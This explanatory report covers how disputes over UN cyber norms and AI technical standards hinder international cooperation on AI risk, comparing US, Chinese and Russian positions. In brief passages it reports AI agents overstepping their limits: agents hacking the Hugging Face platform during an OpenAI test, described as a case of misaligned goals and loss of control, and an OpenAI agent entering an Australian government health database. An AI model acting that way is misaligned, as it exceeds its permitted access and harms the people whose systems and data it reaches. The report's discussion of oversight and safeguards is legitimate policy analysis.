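# How disputes over cyber norms and technical standards hinder international cooperation on AI risk

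## What is negotiated, and where

Two kinds of international rule-making matter for the risk from artificial intelligence (AI), meaning serious harm across borders from the misuse, failure or loss of control of AI systems. At the United Nations, governments have negotiated since 1998 over how states should behave in cyberspace. In specialised standards bodies, engineers, companies and officials write technical standards, which set out how to build, test or manage a technology. Governments disagree about who should make such rules, whether the rules should be binding, and whose technology they should favour, and these disagreements now extend to talks on AI.

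A case from 2026 shows how the two kinds of rule overlap. The American company Anthropic used an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, to search widely used software for security flaws. Anthropic reported that within a few weeks the model had found thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to the software's developers, many of them critical. In a later update on open-source software, Anthropic said the model had found 23,019 suspected flaws, including 6,202 that it rated high or critical in severity. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic's staff, checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They found that 1,587 were real and confirmed the high or critical rating for 1,094.

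An AI model that lists flaws in software can help defenders repair it and attackers break in. In New York, diplomats in a UN forum on the security of information and communications technology (ICT, the UN's usual term for what others call cyber) discuss questions of state conduct, such as whether a government may use one of these flaws against another country's power grid. Experts from several dozen countries work on technical standards in a subcommittee of two Geneva organisations, ISO and IEC, including what tests a developer should run on such a model before releasing it. Neither group has authority over the other.

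### Treaties, norms and standards

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. Governments negotiate it, and it binds only the states that consent to it, usually by ratification. A state that breaks a treaty must end the breach and make reparation to the injured state. The injured state may respond with proportionate countermeasures or, if both sides have accepted the court's jurisdiction, sue at the International Court of Justice. Enforcement is often weak, but the injured state at least has a legal claim. The most important treaty for cyberspace is the UN Charter of 1945, which governments agree applies to their use of information and communications technology.

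A cyber norm is a shared, usually non-binding expectation of how states should behave. UN member states reaffirmed eleven of them in the General Assembly's *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (2025), the final report of an Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG) that every member state could join. The norms are part of the UN framework for responsible state behaviour, which also includes international law, confidence-building measures (such as a directory of national contact points) and help for countries that lack capacity.

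Three of the eleven norms are directly relevant to the case above. Under norm (f), a state should not conduct or knowingly support cyber activity that breaches its international obligations and intentionally damages critical infrastructure. Under norm (c), a state should not knowingly let anyone use its territory for internationally wrongful acts carried out with ICT. Under norm (i), which concerns the supply chain, states should take reasonable steps to keep ICT products trustworthy and should try to prevent the spread of malicious tools and hidden harmful functions.

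Breaking a norm has no legal consequence of its own. Other governments can judge a state's conduct against the norm and criticise it in public, and they may penalise the state in ways already open to them. If the same act also violates international law, the legal consequences come from that law. Norm (f) answers the power-grid question only in outline. It covers only activity that is already unlawful, so a government that considered its attack on a power grid lawful, say as part of an armed conflict, would deny that the norm applied. States have also acknowledged that they need to study further how and when principles of humanitarian law, such as proportionality, apply to ICT operations. Each state also decides for itself which of its infrastructure counts as critical.

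A technical standard is an agreed specification or procedure for building, testing or managing a technology. In *Negotiating technical standards for artificial intelligence*, a handbook for diplomats and engineers, Hogeveen, Basu and colleagues (2024) identify three elements in the usual definition: subject experts write the document, they reach consensus on it, and a recognised body approves it. Hogeveen and colleagues describe an ideal in which technical soundness, rather than politics, decides the content, but they add that the people who write standards bring their own beliefs and values to the work.

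That caution seems especially apt for AI. A standard for a mechanical part deals with dimensions and tolerances, but AI standards combine technical matters with broader social ones, as *Small Yards, Big Tents* (Kerry, 2024) points out. It is hard to see how a committee could define an acceptable test for a flaw-finding model without some view of which harms count. Standards are voluntary at first. A company that ignores one may lose a certificate or a customer, but it faces legal penalties only if a law or contract has made the standard compulsory.

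### The bodies and how they decide

| Body | Who sits in it | How it decides | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly and its First Committee | All UN member states | Majority vote, or without a vote if nobody asks for one | Resolutions, mostly recommendations; new UN bodies |
| Global Mechanism on ICT security | All UN member states; accredited outsiders may speak | Consensus of states | Reports and recommendations |
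| International Telecommunication Union (ITU) | Governments, with companies and universities in the technical work | Agreement where possible; governments hold the votes | Voluntary standards and a few treaties |
| ISO and IEC, through subcommittee SC 42 | National standards bodies, one per country | Agreement among experts, then national ballots | Voluntary standards and specifications |
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity | The experts settle their own text | Scientific reports and briefs |
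| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Governments, with companies, researchers and civil society | No binding decisions | Discussion and a co-chairs' summary |

The First Committee of the UN General Assembly deals with disarmament and international security. It has the same members as the Assembly and debates and votes on draft resolutions before the Assembly does. The Assembly's resolutions on such matters do not bind states. Their practical effect is to create bodies and set each body's mandate, meaning the subjects and tasks that member states have authorised it to take up.

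The UN General Assembly can adopt resolutions with or without a vote. On 1 December 2025 it adopted *Open-ended Working Group on Security of and in the Use of Information* (2025), the resolution behind the Global Mechanism, without a vote. Two weeks later it passed *Information and communications technologies for sustainable development* (2025) by 181 votes to 2, with one abstention. Votes do not always produce coherent decisions. According to Mráz and Filipová's *Regular Institutional Dialogue* (2026), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, the Assembly approved two competing resolutions in December 2018, by 119 votes to 46 and by 138 to 12. This set up two parallel groups on the same subject, and following both was hardest for small delegations.

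The Global Mechanism replaced those temporary groups with a single permanent forum. It is a subsidiary body of the Assembly and reports to the First Committee, according to CADE's *OEWG 2021-2025 adopts its Final Report*. It works in five-year cycles, with one week of plenary meetings each July, one week of smaller thematic groups each December, and a review conference in the fifth year, which is 2030 for the current cycle. Companies, charities and academics can apply for accreditation, but any state may object. The chair then consults for up to three months, and continues consulting if states still cannot agree.

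At the Mechanism's first plenary session, in July 2026, delegations described AI as a force multiplier that automates the discovery of vulnerabilities, as Anthropic's model does. Delegations also asked the Mechanism not to duplicate other UN discussions on AI governance. This account comes from UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a set of meeting summaries that UNIDIR prepared with AI tools and warns may contain errors. The Mechanism covers the use of ICT in international security, so it can discuss what a state does with a flaw-finding model much more readily than how a company should test one.

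The ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications, is unusual in producing both voluntary standards, called Recommendations, and treaties, such as the one that governs the use of radio frequencies. Because governments hold the votes, they compete to lead the agency, and the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes its elections as increasingly contentious.

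The members of ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission) are national standards bodies, and neither organisation is a UN agency. Kerry notes that some of these national bodies are arms of government while others are independent. ISO's American member, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), is a private nonprofit, while its Chinese member is a government agency. ISO and IEC share a committee on information technology, JTC 1, and in 2017 they created a subcommittee, SC 42, to write standards for AI. ISO lists ANSI as the subcommittee's secretariat, the office that handles its documents and ballots. SC 42 reports to JTC 1 and submitted its *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) for review at JTC 1's November 2025 meeting in Chengdu. By Kerry's count, SC 42 had issued 17 standards and reports by March 2024 and was working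 on 27 more.

The two newest bodies, the UN's scientific panel on AI and its dialogue on AI, deal with AI itself, but only outside the military domain. The panel assesses evidence but does not make rules. Its first thematic brief, in September 2026, followed an incident in which AI agents (software that carries out tasks on its own) hacked the online platform Hugging Face during a test that OpenAI had started. The panel's co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, said that three conditions for loss of control had occurred together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. The UN's account appears in Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026). Governments can discuss such findings in the dialogue, but it cannot require a developer to change its tests.

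No body in the table ranks above the rest on AI. The Carnegie Endowment's paper calls an arrangement like this a regime complex, a collection of overlapping institutions without a hierarchy. This has advantages for a subject as broad as AI, since a scientific assessment and a military restraint hardly need the same members or procedure. But the forums can leave some subjects uncovered, and a government unhappy with one forum can take its proposal to another, a practice known as forum shopping. State misuse of the flaw-finding model, for example, belongs in the Global Mechanism, the model's testing in SC 42, and the evidence about its dangers with the scientific panel, but nobody has the task of putting the three together.

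### How a standard acquires force

SC 42's series on AI testing, numbered 42119, has parts at almost every stage of the standards process, which begins with a proposal. Singapore proposed a specification for testing generative AI, according to SmartCitiesWorld's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing genAI systems*. The article appeared before an SC 42 meeting that expected more than 35 national bodies and over 250 experts. ISO/IEC listed the specification as a new proposal, Part 8 of the series, covering the assessment of systems that answer text prompts with text. The methods include red teaming, in which testers attack a system to expose its weaknesses.

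A proposal becomes an approved work item if enough national bodies vote for it and offer experts to work on it. A working group then starts drafting. The ISO/IEC entry for Part 8 shows that it has been approved and that the group has prepared a draft. A separate part devoted entirely to red teaming reached the same early stage in April 2025, according to the ISO/IEC entry in Serbia's national catalogue. National bodies follow the drafting through their own committees. In Germany, a committee on trustworthiness follows the SC 42 group responsible for the overview of AI testing, as the German listing of ISO/IEC (2025) shows.

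The committee draft comes next. National bodies send in comments, and the experts revise the text until no serious opposition remains or they give up. A full international standard then goes to a ballot of the national members. Under the two organisations' rules, it needs two-thirds of the votes from countries active in the committee, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast can be negative. The parts of the testing series described here are technical specifications, a lighter type of document that the German body lists as a "pre-standard", and they need only a two-thirds vote within the committee. The part on verification and validation, which means checking that a system meets its specification and suits its purpose, has reached the final-draft stage (ISO/IEC, 2026).

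Publishing a standard does not by itself change the law. ISO/IEC (2025) published the overview of AI testing in November 2025, and the Estonian catalogue lists "None" for directives or regulations connected with it. Developers anywhere may ignore the document, though three routes can change that.

Legislation is the most direct way to give a technical standard legal force. A parliament can make the standard compulsory, or it can write a general duty into law and treat compliance with the standard as evidence that a company has met the duty. The European Union uses the second method. The European Commission asks European standards organisations for "harmonised standards", which override national ones, and Kerry observes that these organisations often adopt ISO and IEC texts, sometimes with changes. A company that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the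 standard covers. A company that doesn't follow it has to prove compliance another way, which can be slow and expensive.

Buyers can enforce a standard through procurement without a new law. A health service or defence ministry writes the standard into a tender, and a supplier that cannot meet it loses the bid. A supplier that promises to meet it but fails is in breach of contract. For large buyers this can work much faster than legislation, though it only affects companies that want their business.

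The third route is through trade rules. Different national requirements for the same product can keep out imports, so the World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on technical barriers to trade requires members to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards. Members are exempt where a standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim, such as national security. A regulation that serves a legitimate aim and follows the international standard is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade. A government that departs from the standard may have to defend its choice in a WTO dispute. However, the agreement covers goods, so it applies more clearly to the AI inside a car or a medical scanner than to a model offered as an online service.

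A text that a few dozen national bodies approved can become the starting point for regulation in countries that sent no expert to the meeting.

### Consensus, agendas and chairs

In UN practice, consensus means adoption without formal objection. The chair asks whether anyone objects to a text and, if no one does, declares it adopted. Sometimes the chair instead circulates the text with a deadline and treats silence as assent, as when the OEWG settled its rules for outside participants in April 2022. A delegation with doubts can let a text through and put its reservations on record. When the Global Mechanism chose its first chair in March 2026, Russia declined to block the appointment but expressed "deep disquiet" about how the UN secretariat had handled the process beforehand, according to the monitoring service Digital Watch's *UN launches Global Mechanism on ICT security, elects chair for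 2026–2027*.

Mráz and Filipová report that some delegations have argued that consensus should not mean strict unanimity or an individual veto, while others have worried about gridlock. The distinction between consensus and unanimity matters for a state that merely dislikes a text, because that state comes under pressure to stay silent, but it seems to make little difference for a state willing to object openly and take the blame.

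Standards bodies interpret consensus more loosely than the Global Mechanism, where a single government's objection can stop a decision. ISO and IEC define consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition from any important part of the interests concerned, and expressly allow for less than unanimity. An AI testing standard can pass even if a national body votes against it.

A state that can block one decision also gains leverage over others. At its first meeting, in 2021, the OEWG failed to adopt its programme of work, although nobody objected to the programme in principle. Mráz and Filipová explain that the real dispute was over the rules on outside participants, and that adopting the programme would have closed the organisational session and made those rules harder to reopen.

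Consensus also shapes the wording of agreements. Mráz and Filipová found that negotiators dropped the more ambitious proposals for the Global Mechanism or left them for later meetings. These included a detailed review of how each state carries out the norms. Governments could interpret the remaining language differently. This compromise is reasonable because it gets every state into one forum, but it also makes a consensus text weak evidence that governments agree on the substance.

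Where any state can block a decision, much of the dispute is over the agenda, because states don't need to veto a subject that is never on it. An early plan for the permanent forum, Digital Watch's *[DRAFT] Elements for the Open-Ended Action-Oriented Permanent Mechanism on ICT Security*, proposed four thematic groups, including one on international law that could discuss additional binding obligations. The version that states adopted has two groups, one for specific security challenges and one for capacity building. States can still raise legal questions in either group or in the plenary, but neither group is dedicated to international law.

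The chair cannot outvote anyone but has considerable influence over what delegations discuss. In the OEWG, the chair put guiding questions to delegations, took the easier subjects first, and combined parts of rival proposals into compromise drafts. Delegations then argued over the chair's text. In the Global Mechanism, the chair also prepares the questions for the thematic groups and may decide whether there is time for outside participants to speak after states in the plenary.

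Even appointments that look clerical can become contested. At the Mechanism's organisational session in March 2026, a central point of discussion was how to appoint the people who would run the two thematic groups, according to Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security discusses procedures, debates co-facilitator appointments*. In July the chair, Ambassador Egriselda López of El Salvador, confirmed Australia and Egypt as co-facilitators of the group on emerging threats to critical infrastructure, and Malaysia and the Netherlands as co-facilitators of the group on capacity building. Some states still argued that the full membership should have chosen them. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs lists the groups' first meetings for 7–11 December 2026. The co-facilitators may then send draft recommendations to the plenary, where any state can object to them.

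## The United States: industry-led standards and no global authority over AI

The United States takes part in many forums where governments discuss AI, but under President Donald Trump it has opposed giving any of them authority over the technology. On 23 September 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned the UN Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). This policy allows talks, voluntary standards and agreements among allies, but the administration rules out an international body that could tell an American company which models it may build or release.

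### The reasons for the policy

The fullest official statement of the US position is the *2025 AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025. A short passage on international bodies, under a heading about countering Chinese influence, lists the UN, the OECD, the G7, the G20, the ITU and ICANN (the nonprofit that coordinates internet names and addresses) among the organisations that have proposed ways to govern AI. The administration supports cooperation among like-minded countries, but complains that too many of these efforts have favoured burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct that clash with American values, or have been influenced by Chinese companies trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

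The administration's remedy, at least in the plan, is to stay in diplomatic and standards bodies and argue its case. The State and Commerce departments are to use the US position there to promote innovation and American values and to counter authoritarian influence. Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) points out that opposition to Chinese influence recurs throughout the plan. The complaint about burdensome regulation, however, seems aimed at least as much at Europe.

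The fear that rivals can steer a global body is grounded in how such bodies work. In the ITU, a government that directs its companies can have all of them back one proposal, while the United States cannot order Google and Microsoft to agree. If the proposal passes, countries with little expertise of their own may copy it into laws or tenders, and American companies then have to meet a specification that a competitor wrote.

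Speed is another concern, since UN members needed 27 years of talks on cyberspace to agree on a permanent forum, while AI companies replace their leading models within months. People outside the administration share this worry. The Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda*, a commentary on a Security Council debate, traces many of the UN's deliberative processes to an era of telegrams. However, the argument also applies to the bodies that the United States prefers. SC 42, the ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI, took about six years to issue its first 17 standards and reports. Speed alone would favour testing by companies and national agencies over any international committee, including a technical one.

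The administration also argues that global rules would restrain the leading developers and leave others free. A limit on the most capable systems would bind the leader first, and Trump has said that the United States leads China "by a lot". A less open government could sign such a limit and let its developers break it, since outsiders cannot easily see what a company is training in a data centre. A breach would be harder to hide in the United States because of its courts, journalists and whistleblowers. In September 2026 the leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries called for binding safety measures on advanced AI, but neither the United States nor China joined them. To US officials, the call can look like countries with few leading developers proposing limits for the countries that have them.

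Not everyone in the industry shares this view, though. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay urging developers to improve their models more slowly and to open the leading laboratories fully to independent evaluators. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported the appeal, while Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, called the fears overblown. The argument about unequal restraint is strong against a rule that nobody can check, but weaker against one that comes with inspections, which is closer to what Amodei requested.

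The preference for industry-led standards long predates this administration. Under a law in force since 1996, federal agencies generally use standards from private consensus bodies instead of writing their own. The rationale is that engineers who build a system know which tests are workable, and that companies will ignore a voluntary standard that doesn't help them. The government still has a role under the Action Plan. The Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology brings companies and researchers together to develop national AI standards, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluates the most advanced models for security risks.

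The administration also wants to export standards along with chips, models and software. It suggests that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, could become global standards in parts of business and research. A standard in this second sense is a product so common that others build around it, without a committee having set it. With either kind of standard, companies have an interest in tests that their own products pass. They also have no special claim to decide how much harm to outsiders is acceptable, which AI standards can hardly avoid addressing.

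The last US argument is that existing principles of international law already apply in cyberspace. Harold Koh, then the State Department's legal adviser, said so in a 2012 speech, and UN members have since agreed that the UN Charter applies there. On this view, a new treaty would add little to the rules on attacking a power grid, and years of negotiation might suggest that states could do as they liked in the meantime. The same reasoning applies if a government uses AI for the attack.

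The administration's position applies less well to accidents. International law mainly binds states, so the administration would leave a company's failures to national authorities. That works best when the company and its victims are in the same country. The Center on International Cooperation notes that on the day Kratsios addressed the Security Council, Australia's prime minister revealed that one of OpenAI's agents had got into a government database of health statistics. An American prosecutor may be able to act, but Australia has no assurance that one will.

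These arguments are compatible with the view that AI is dangerous. In the Action Plan, the administration accepts that the most powerful systems may create new risks in cyberattacks and in the development of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It assigns US agencies to evaluate those risks with developers. Where it needs other countries, it looks first to allies. It wants them to adopt screening of synthetic DNA orders and to match US export controls through smaller groups, without relying solely on multilateral treaty bodies.

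### The September 2026 speech and the new name

Trump put the policy more bluntly in his address to the General Assembly on 22 September 2026. Less than an hour earlier, Secretary-General António Guterres had called for "responsible pacing of AI" and further safeguards (Borenstein, 2026, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*). Trump replied by rejecting what he called a "globalist scheme" to control the technology. Stan (2026), in *Trump tells the UN that AI is now ‘super intelligence’*, found no official transcript that day and noted that outlets' versions of the speech differed in places, but several include this phrase.

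Trump gave economic and political reasons for rejecting international regulation of AI. He said he would not stifle the growth of something bigger than the industrial revolution, and he compared people who warn about AI to people who warn about global warming. AFP's *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026) adds that scientists overwhelmingly agree on the human causes of climate change. The comparison does little to support the US case, because a government can think the UN is the wrong place to manage a risk without calling the risk a hoax, as Trump has.

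The Trump administration claims authority over AI developers but objects to sharing it with an international body. Trump told the Assembly that the United States would watch AI closely through the Department of Justice, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). A Reuters summary in The Straits Times' *Trump at UN* (2026) also reports him saying that US law enforcement would rein in the sector if needed. His administration had already used its powers against one developer, Anthropic. Roytburg reports that the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk and that the administration stalled the release of its Mythos model.

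Kratsios had already told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected centralised governance of AI, according to NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*. The National Interest's *Kratsios On AI*, a supporter's account, describes his tone as respectful but firm. In 2026 the president delivered the message himself and devoted more of it to the motives of those who warn about AI.

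He also announced that US government documents would use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", because "artificial" made the technology sound fake. The same day, Michael Drager, a deputy assistant secretary in the State Department's Bureau of International Organization Affairs, told staff by email to change the term in all "documents and positions" and to use the abbreviation "SI" in remarks and press material. The bureau oversees US missions to the UN and other multilateral agencies. The Associated Press obtained the email and reported on it in *US diplomats told to use term ‘super intelligence’ not ‘artificial intelligence’* (ABC News, 2026), but could not establish whether other bureaus or agencies had received similar orders.

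US representatives used the new term at the Security Council the next day, while leaders who spoke after Trump in the Assembly kept the old one. The change may complicate negotiations somewhat. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, so applying it to every AI product makes it harder to discuss the most dangerous systems separately. UN mandates refer to "artificial intelligence", and when a text needs consensus, one delegation can delay it over a word. It is not yet clear whether US diplomats will insist on the new term in agreed texts or use it only in their own.

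Trump's tone softened in November. Early that month he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed...* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but added that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (2026). Guardrails that the United States adopts at home, or agrees directly with China, are compatible with everything Kratsios told the Council. Trump seems more willing to accept that AI needs managing, but his view of who should manage it seems to have changed much less.

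### What changed from earlier policy

In March 2024 the United States sponsored the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which called for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems. The US ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, told AP (2024) that the resolution "aims to build international consensus on a shared approach" to designing and using AI. More than 120 countries, including China, co-sponsored it, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote.

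President Joe Biden's administration also took AI to the Security Council. In December 2024 Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired a meeting that the United Nations called a signature event of that month's US presidency of the Council. Blinken spoke of AI's use in finding new medicines and predicting disasters, and warned that it could help hackers make cyberattacks more destructive and harder to trace, according to VOA's *Ensuring Artificial Intelligence Remains a Force for Good*. In *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*, Britain's deputy ambassador, James Kariuki, thanked the United States for its international leadership on AI governance and cited the Assembly resolution. In the ITU, the United States helped propose the agency's first AI resolution in 2022 and has since sought to amend it.

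Much of the policy stayed the same after the change of president. The 2024 resolution was not binding, covered only civilian uses of AI and created no regulator. Biden's officials also preferred standards written by private bodies, held that existing law applied in cyberspace, and worried about Chinese influence in the ITU. Neither Biden nor Trump proposed an international authority that could overrule an American developer.

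The Biden and Trump administrations wanted different things from the UN, short of a global authority over AI. Biden's diplomats treated the risks as a shared problem and sought wide agreement on principles. They also endorsed multistakeholder governance, in which companies, engineers and civil society make rules alongside governments. The Trump White House has not expressed support for that model, or for the UN and other multilateral bodies, according to Tech Policy Press' *The US aims to win the AI race*. The United States used to draft UN resolutions on AI and now warns about where they might lead. Although these resolutions are voluntary, the change matters because most of what the UN can produce on AI is voluntary.

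### Bodies the United States has left and kept

On 7 January 2026 Trump signed a memorandum ordering withdrawal from 66 international organisations, 31 of them UN bodies. Most have little to do with technology, but they include the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, through which governments and companies coordinate help for countries with weak cyber defences, and the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes human rights on the internet. The United States had already announced that it would leave UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, which has issued a recommendation on AI ethics. That withdrawal takes effect at the end of December 2026.

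The memorandum did not cover the ITU, and the United States remains a UN member and keeps its permanent seat and veto on the Security Council. US membership in ISO does not depend on the White House in the same way, because ANSI, a private organization, holds both the membership and the SC 42 secretariat. Tech Policy Press suggests that the administration considers the ITU more important to AI competition than other UN agencies, and notes that ITU groups have published over 150 AI-related standards.

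Trump told the Assembly that the UN had "great, great potential". *What Trump Said at the UN Was Important* (2026), written for the Council on Foreign Relations by Esther Brimmer, who once ran the State Department bureau that received Drager's email, concludes that the United States does not seem ready to abandon the UN entirely. Washington is also trying to shrink the organisation from within. Lachter (2026), in *Jeff Bartos says UN reform is no longer an 'oxymoron'*, reports that in June 2026 Bartos, a US ambassador to the UN, credited member states with cutting $570 million and 2,900 positions. Patrick and Zaritsky (2026), in *The UN Isn’t Declining. It’s Decomposing*, argue that the US is pulling the organisation apart by supporting some UN functions and neglecting others.

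The United States has therefore kept most of its power to block proposals, since it can veto a Security Council resolution and object to a recommendation in the Global Mechanism, but it has probably lost some of its power to get proposals adopted. Votes in the General Assembly and the ITU come largely from smaller and poorer countries, for which training and technical help are among the highest priorities. Leaving a forum that coordinates such help saves little money and gives up a source of goodwill. The exit from the Freedom Online Coalition is hard to reconcile with the Action Plan, because the coalition existed partly to organise democracies against the authoritarian influence that the administration wants to counter.

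### Whether absence lets China write the rules

The main domestic criticism comes from people who share the administration's aim of beating China. In *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) argue that the administration treats multilateral standards bodies as an obstacle to innovation when it should be competing for influence in them. Both work at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, and Fedasiuk previously advised the State Department on China. They accept that China's engagement may be more performance than substance, but think China gains diplomatically from it anyway.

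Wong and Fedasiuk describe three ways for Chinese rules to spread. China can work through international standards bodies, to which it says it sent 505 proposals in 2025. It can make regional arrangements, such as its agreement with Southeast Asian countries to launch an AI safety network. The third way, which they consider the most consequential, is to supply digital infrastructure to countries that may then adopt its rules. By their figures, Chinese companies have financed or won contracts for over $22 billion of digital infrastructure in 106 countries since 2017. A ministry that buys Chinese data centres and takes advice from Chinese consultants may adopt Chinese-style regulation because it is convenient.

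Wong and Fedasiuk use a Chinese standard for generative AI, TC260-003, to show how Chinese rules could hurt American companies. The standard requires developers to sample 4,000 items from each source of training data and reject the source if more than five per cent contain "illegal and negative" information, which includes politically sensitive material. If other countries copied the rule, Chinese models would already comply, while an American company would have to build a separate version for each such market, stay out, or accept the censorship. Wong and Fedasiuk note that Google entered China with a censored search engine in 2006 and withdrew in 2010. They expect the problem to be worse for generative AI, because a model's answers are harder to filter than a list of links.

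Wong and Fedasiuk explain how US companies could lose markets, but they give less evidence that companies are losing them in this way. Their examples of adoption are modest: an announcement of joint AI standards with Laos and Cambodia, and efforts to translate Chinese standards for use in Southeast Asia. They also acknowledge a debate over whether China's many proposals reflect real skill or an effort to submit as many as possible. If Chinese standards spread mainly through infrastructure, a more active US delegation in New York or Geneva would not stop them.

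This gap gives the administration its best answer, as far as one can infer from the Action Plan. The plan includes a Commerce Department programme to offer foreign buyers complete packages of American hardware, models, software and standards, on the theory that countries which cannot get them will turn to rivals. A government that runs its services on American systems has less reason to copy Chinese rules, whatever a UN resolution recommends. The administration can also point out that the plan calls for diplomats to compete for influence in standards bodies, so the real disagreement is over UN governance, not standards.

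The answer depends on the administration carrying out its plan. Wong and Fedasiuk write that export controls have dominated the international part of the plan in practice, and controls do not settle who writes the rules in markets where China already sells. The Atlantic Council adds that the controls also limit what the United States can export as a full package, and it considers governance the country's weakest layer. Some buyers may not want the package. Chatham House notes that Chinese companies offer strong open models, which appeal to governments that want more control than a contract with an American provider would give them.

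Wong and Fedasiuk want the United States to seek common ground with Japan, Singapore, Britain, Canada and India, each of which is developing its own approach to AI. They concede that Americans would first have to agree on what they want other countries to do with the technology. The Action Plan is much clearer about what US diplomats should oppose than about what they should propose, beyond innovation and American values. A delegation needs a proposal to draft a standard or win a vote.

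## China and Russia: rules made by states

China and Russia have made detailed proposals, which American diplomats lack. In May 2023 Russia submitted an outline for a UN convention on "international information security", and in July 2026 governments met in Shanghai to sign China's agreement on a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Both governments think states should write the rules for digital technology, and that companies, engineers and campaigners should at most advise them.

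### Sovereignty and an equal voice

Sovereignty gives a state authority over its own territory and protects it from outside interference. Most governments accept that this authority covers the servers and cables inside their borders. China and Russia extend it to what people there read and post online, a position often called cyber sovereignty. The *Updated Concept of the Convention of the United Nations*, Russia's 2023 outline, claims that every state has the right to manage its "information and cultural space" under its own laws.

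The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation is a security and economic group whose members include China, Russia, India and Iran. Its leaders want to coordinate rules and technical standards for AI while respecting national sovereignty, according to Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*.

China and Russia also argue that every UN member should have an equal say. A country needs trained engineers and a travel budget to influence a standards committee, but in the General Assembly Kiribati has the same vote as the United States. People in countries without an AI industry will still suffer some of AI's harms, and only their governments can negotiate for them abroad. This is a serious argument, but it is much stronger when a government answers to its people and does not jail its critics.

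Equality among states also explains why China firmly defends consensus. In July 2026, a Chinese delegate objected to letting the chair of the Global Mechanism pick discussion topics based on which seemed to have more support. According to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), the delegate argued that this would turn consensus into a kind of voting, and that the forum's conclusions could become global rules only if all countries accepted them.

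### Why "information security" worries Western governments

Cybersecurity means protecting computers, networks and data from intrusion, damage and disruption. Engineers often use "information security" for much the same thing, but in Russian and Chinese diplomacy the term also covers the effect of information on a society. For example, hackers taking over a television station would be a cybersecurity problem, while information security in this broader sense can also include a foreign broadcaster's report accusing the president of corruption.

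Russia's outline lists computer attacks as threats, but also information that harms the "spiritual, moral and cultural environment" of a state and threatens the lives and safety of its citizens. Read strictly, the clause covers only content that does both, which would exclude most journalism. But Russia proposes no one other than the state to judge whether a report meets both conditions. It also counts the lack of institutions for online "de-anonymization" as part of the threat, arguing that anonymity makes attackers hard to trace, though the same institutions could also be used to trace dissidents.

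This wide definition follows from how Russian officials and scholars think about information. Russian specialists regard it as a strategic resource comparable to a "gold and foreign currency reserve", according to *Chapter 6. International Information Security and Russia's National Interests*, from the PIR Center, a Moscow think tank. If information is a national reserve, foreign influence over it can look like theft. *Online Warfare* (2021), from the Polish institute PISM, notes that Russia's 2021 policy on the subject emphasises the political and social side of confrontation between states and promotes a "sovereign internet".

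Western governments worry about what such language would permit in a treaty. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights allows a state to restrict expression for reasons such as national security or public order, but only if the restriction is lawful and necessary. Russia's outline affirms free expression and allows restrictions for similar reasons "in accordance with the legislation", without mentioning necessity. It cites the covenant's paragraph granting the freedom but omits the next one, which limits the restrictions. A government with a broad law against "extremism" could satisfy Russia's wording much more easily than the covenant's.

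Russia would also bar states from using ICT to interfere in each other's internal affairs, and from spreading hostile propaganda for that purpose. Combined with a definition of threats that includes content, this ban could let a government treat foreign reporting, or a foreign tool for evading its censorship, as a breach of international law.

The wider term, information security, matters for AI because a chatbot's output is itself information. Diplomats with a mandate for cybersecurity could discuss a model that helps someone break into a power grid, while a mandate for information security would also let them discuss a model that gives an unwelcome account of the war in Ukraine. China's domestic rules already mix the two subjects. ANSI's *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025) notes that Chinese regulations touching on AI prioritise security and ethical reviews along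 with "core socialist values". When Chinese and Western officials call for safe AI, they may have partly different harms in mind, although both would presumably want to prevent attacks on power grids.

### Russia's case for a binding treaty

Russia brought information security to the UN in 1998 with a draft resolution that the General Assembly adopted without a vote. In it, the Assembly invited governments to give their views on threats, on definitions, and on whether to develop international principles. The resolution imposed no rules, but it put information security on the UN's agenda, where it has stayed. In a Russian account of these efforts, Boyko (2021) also counts the Open-Ended Working Group among Russia's important contributions.

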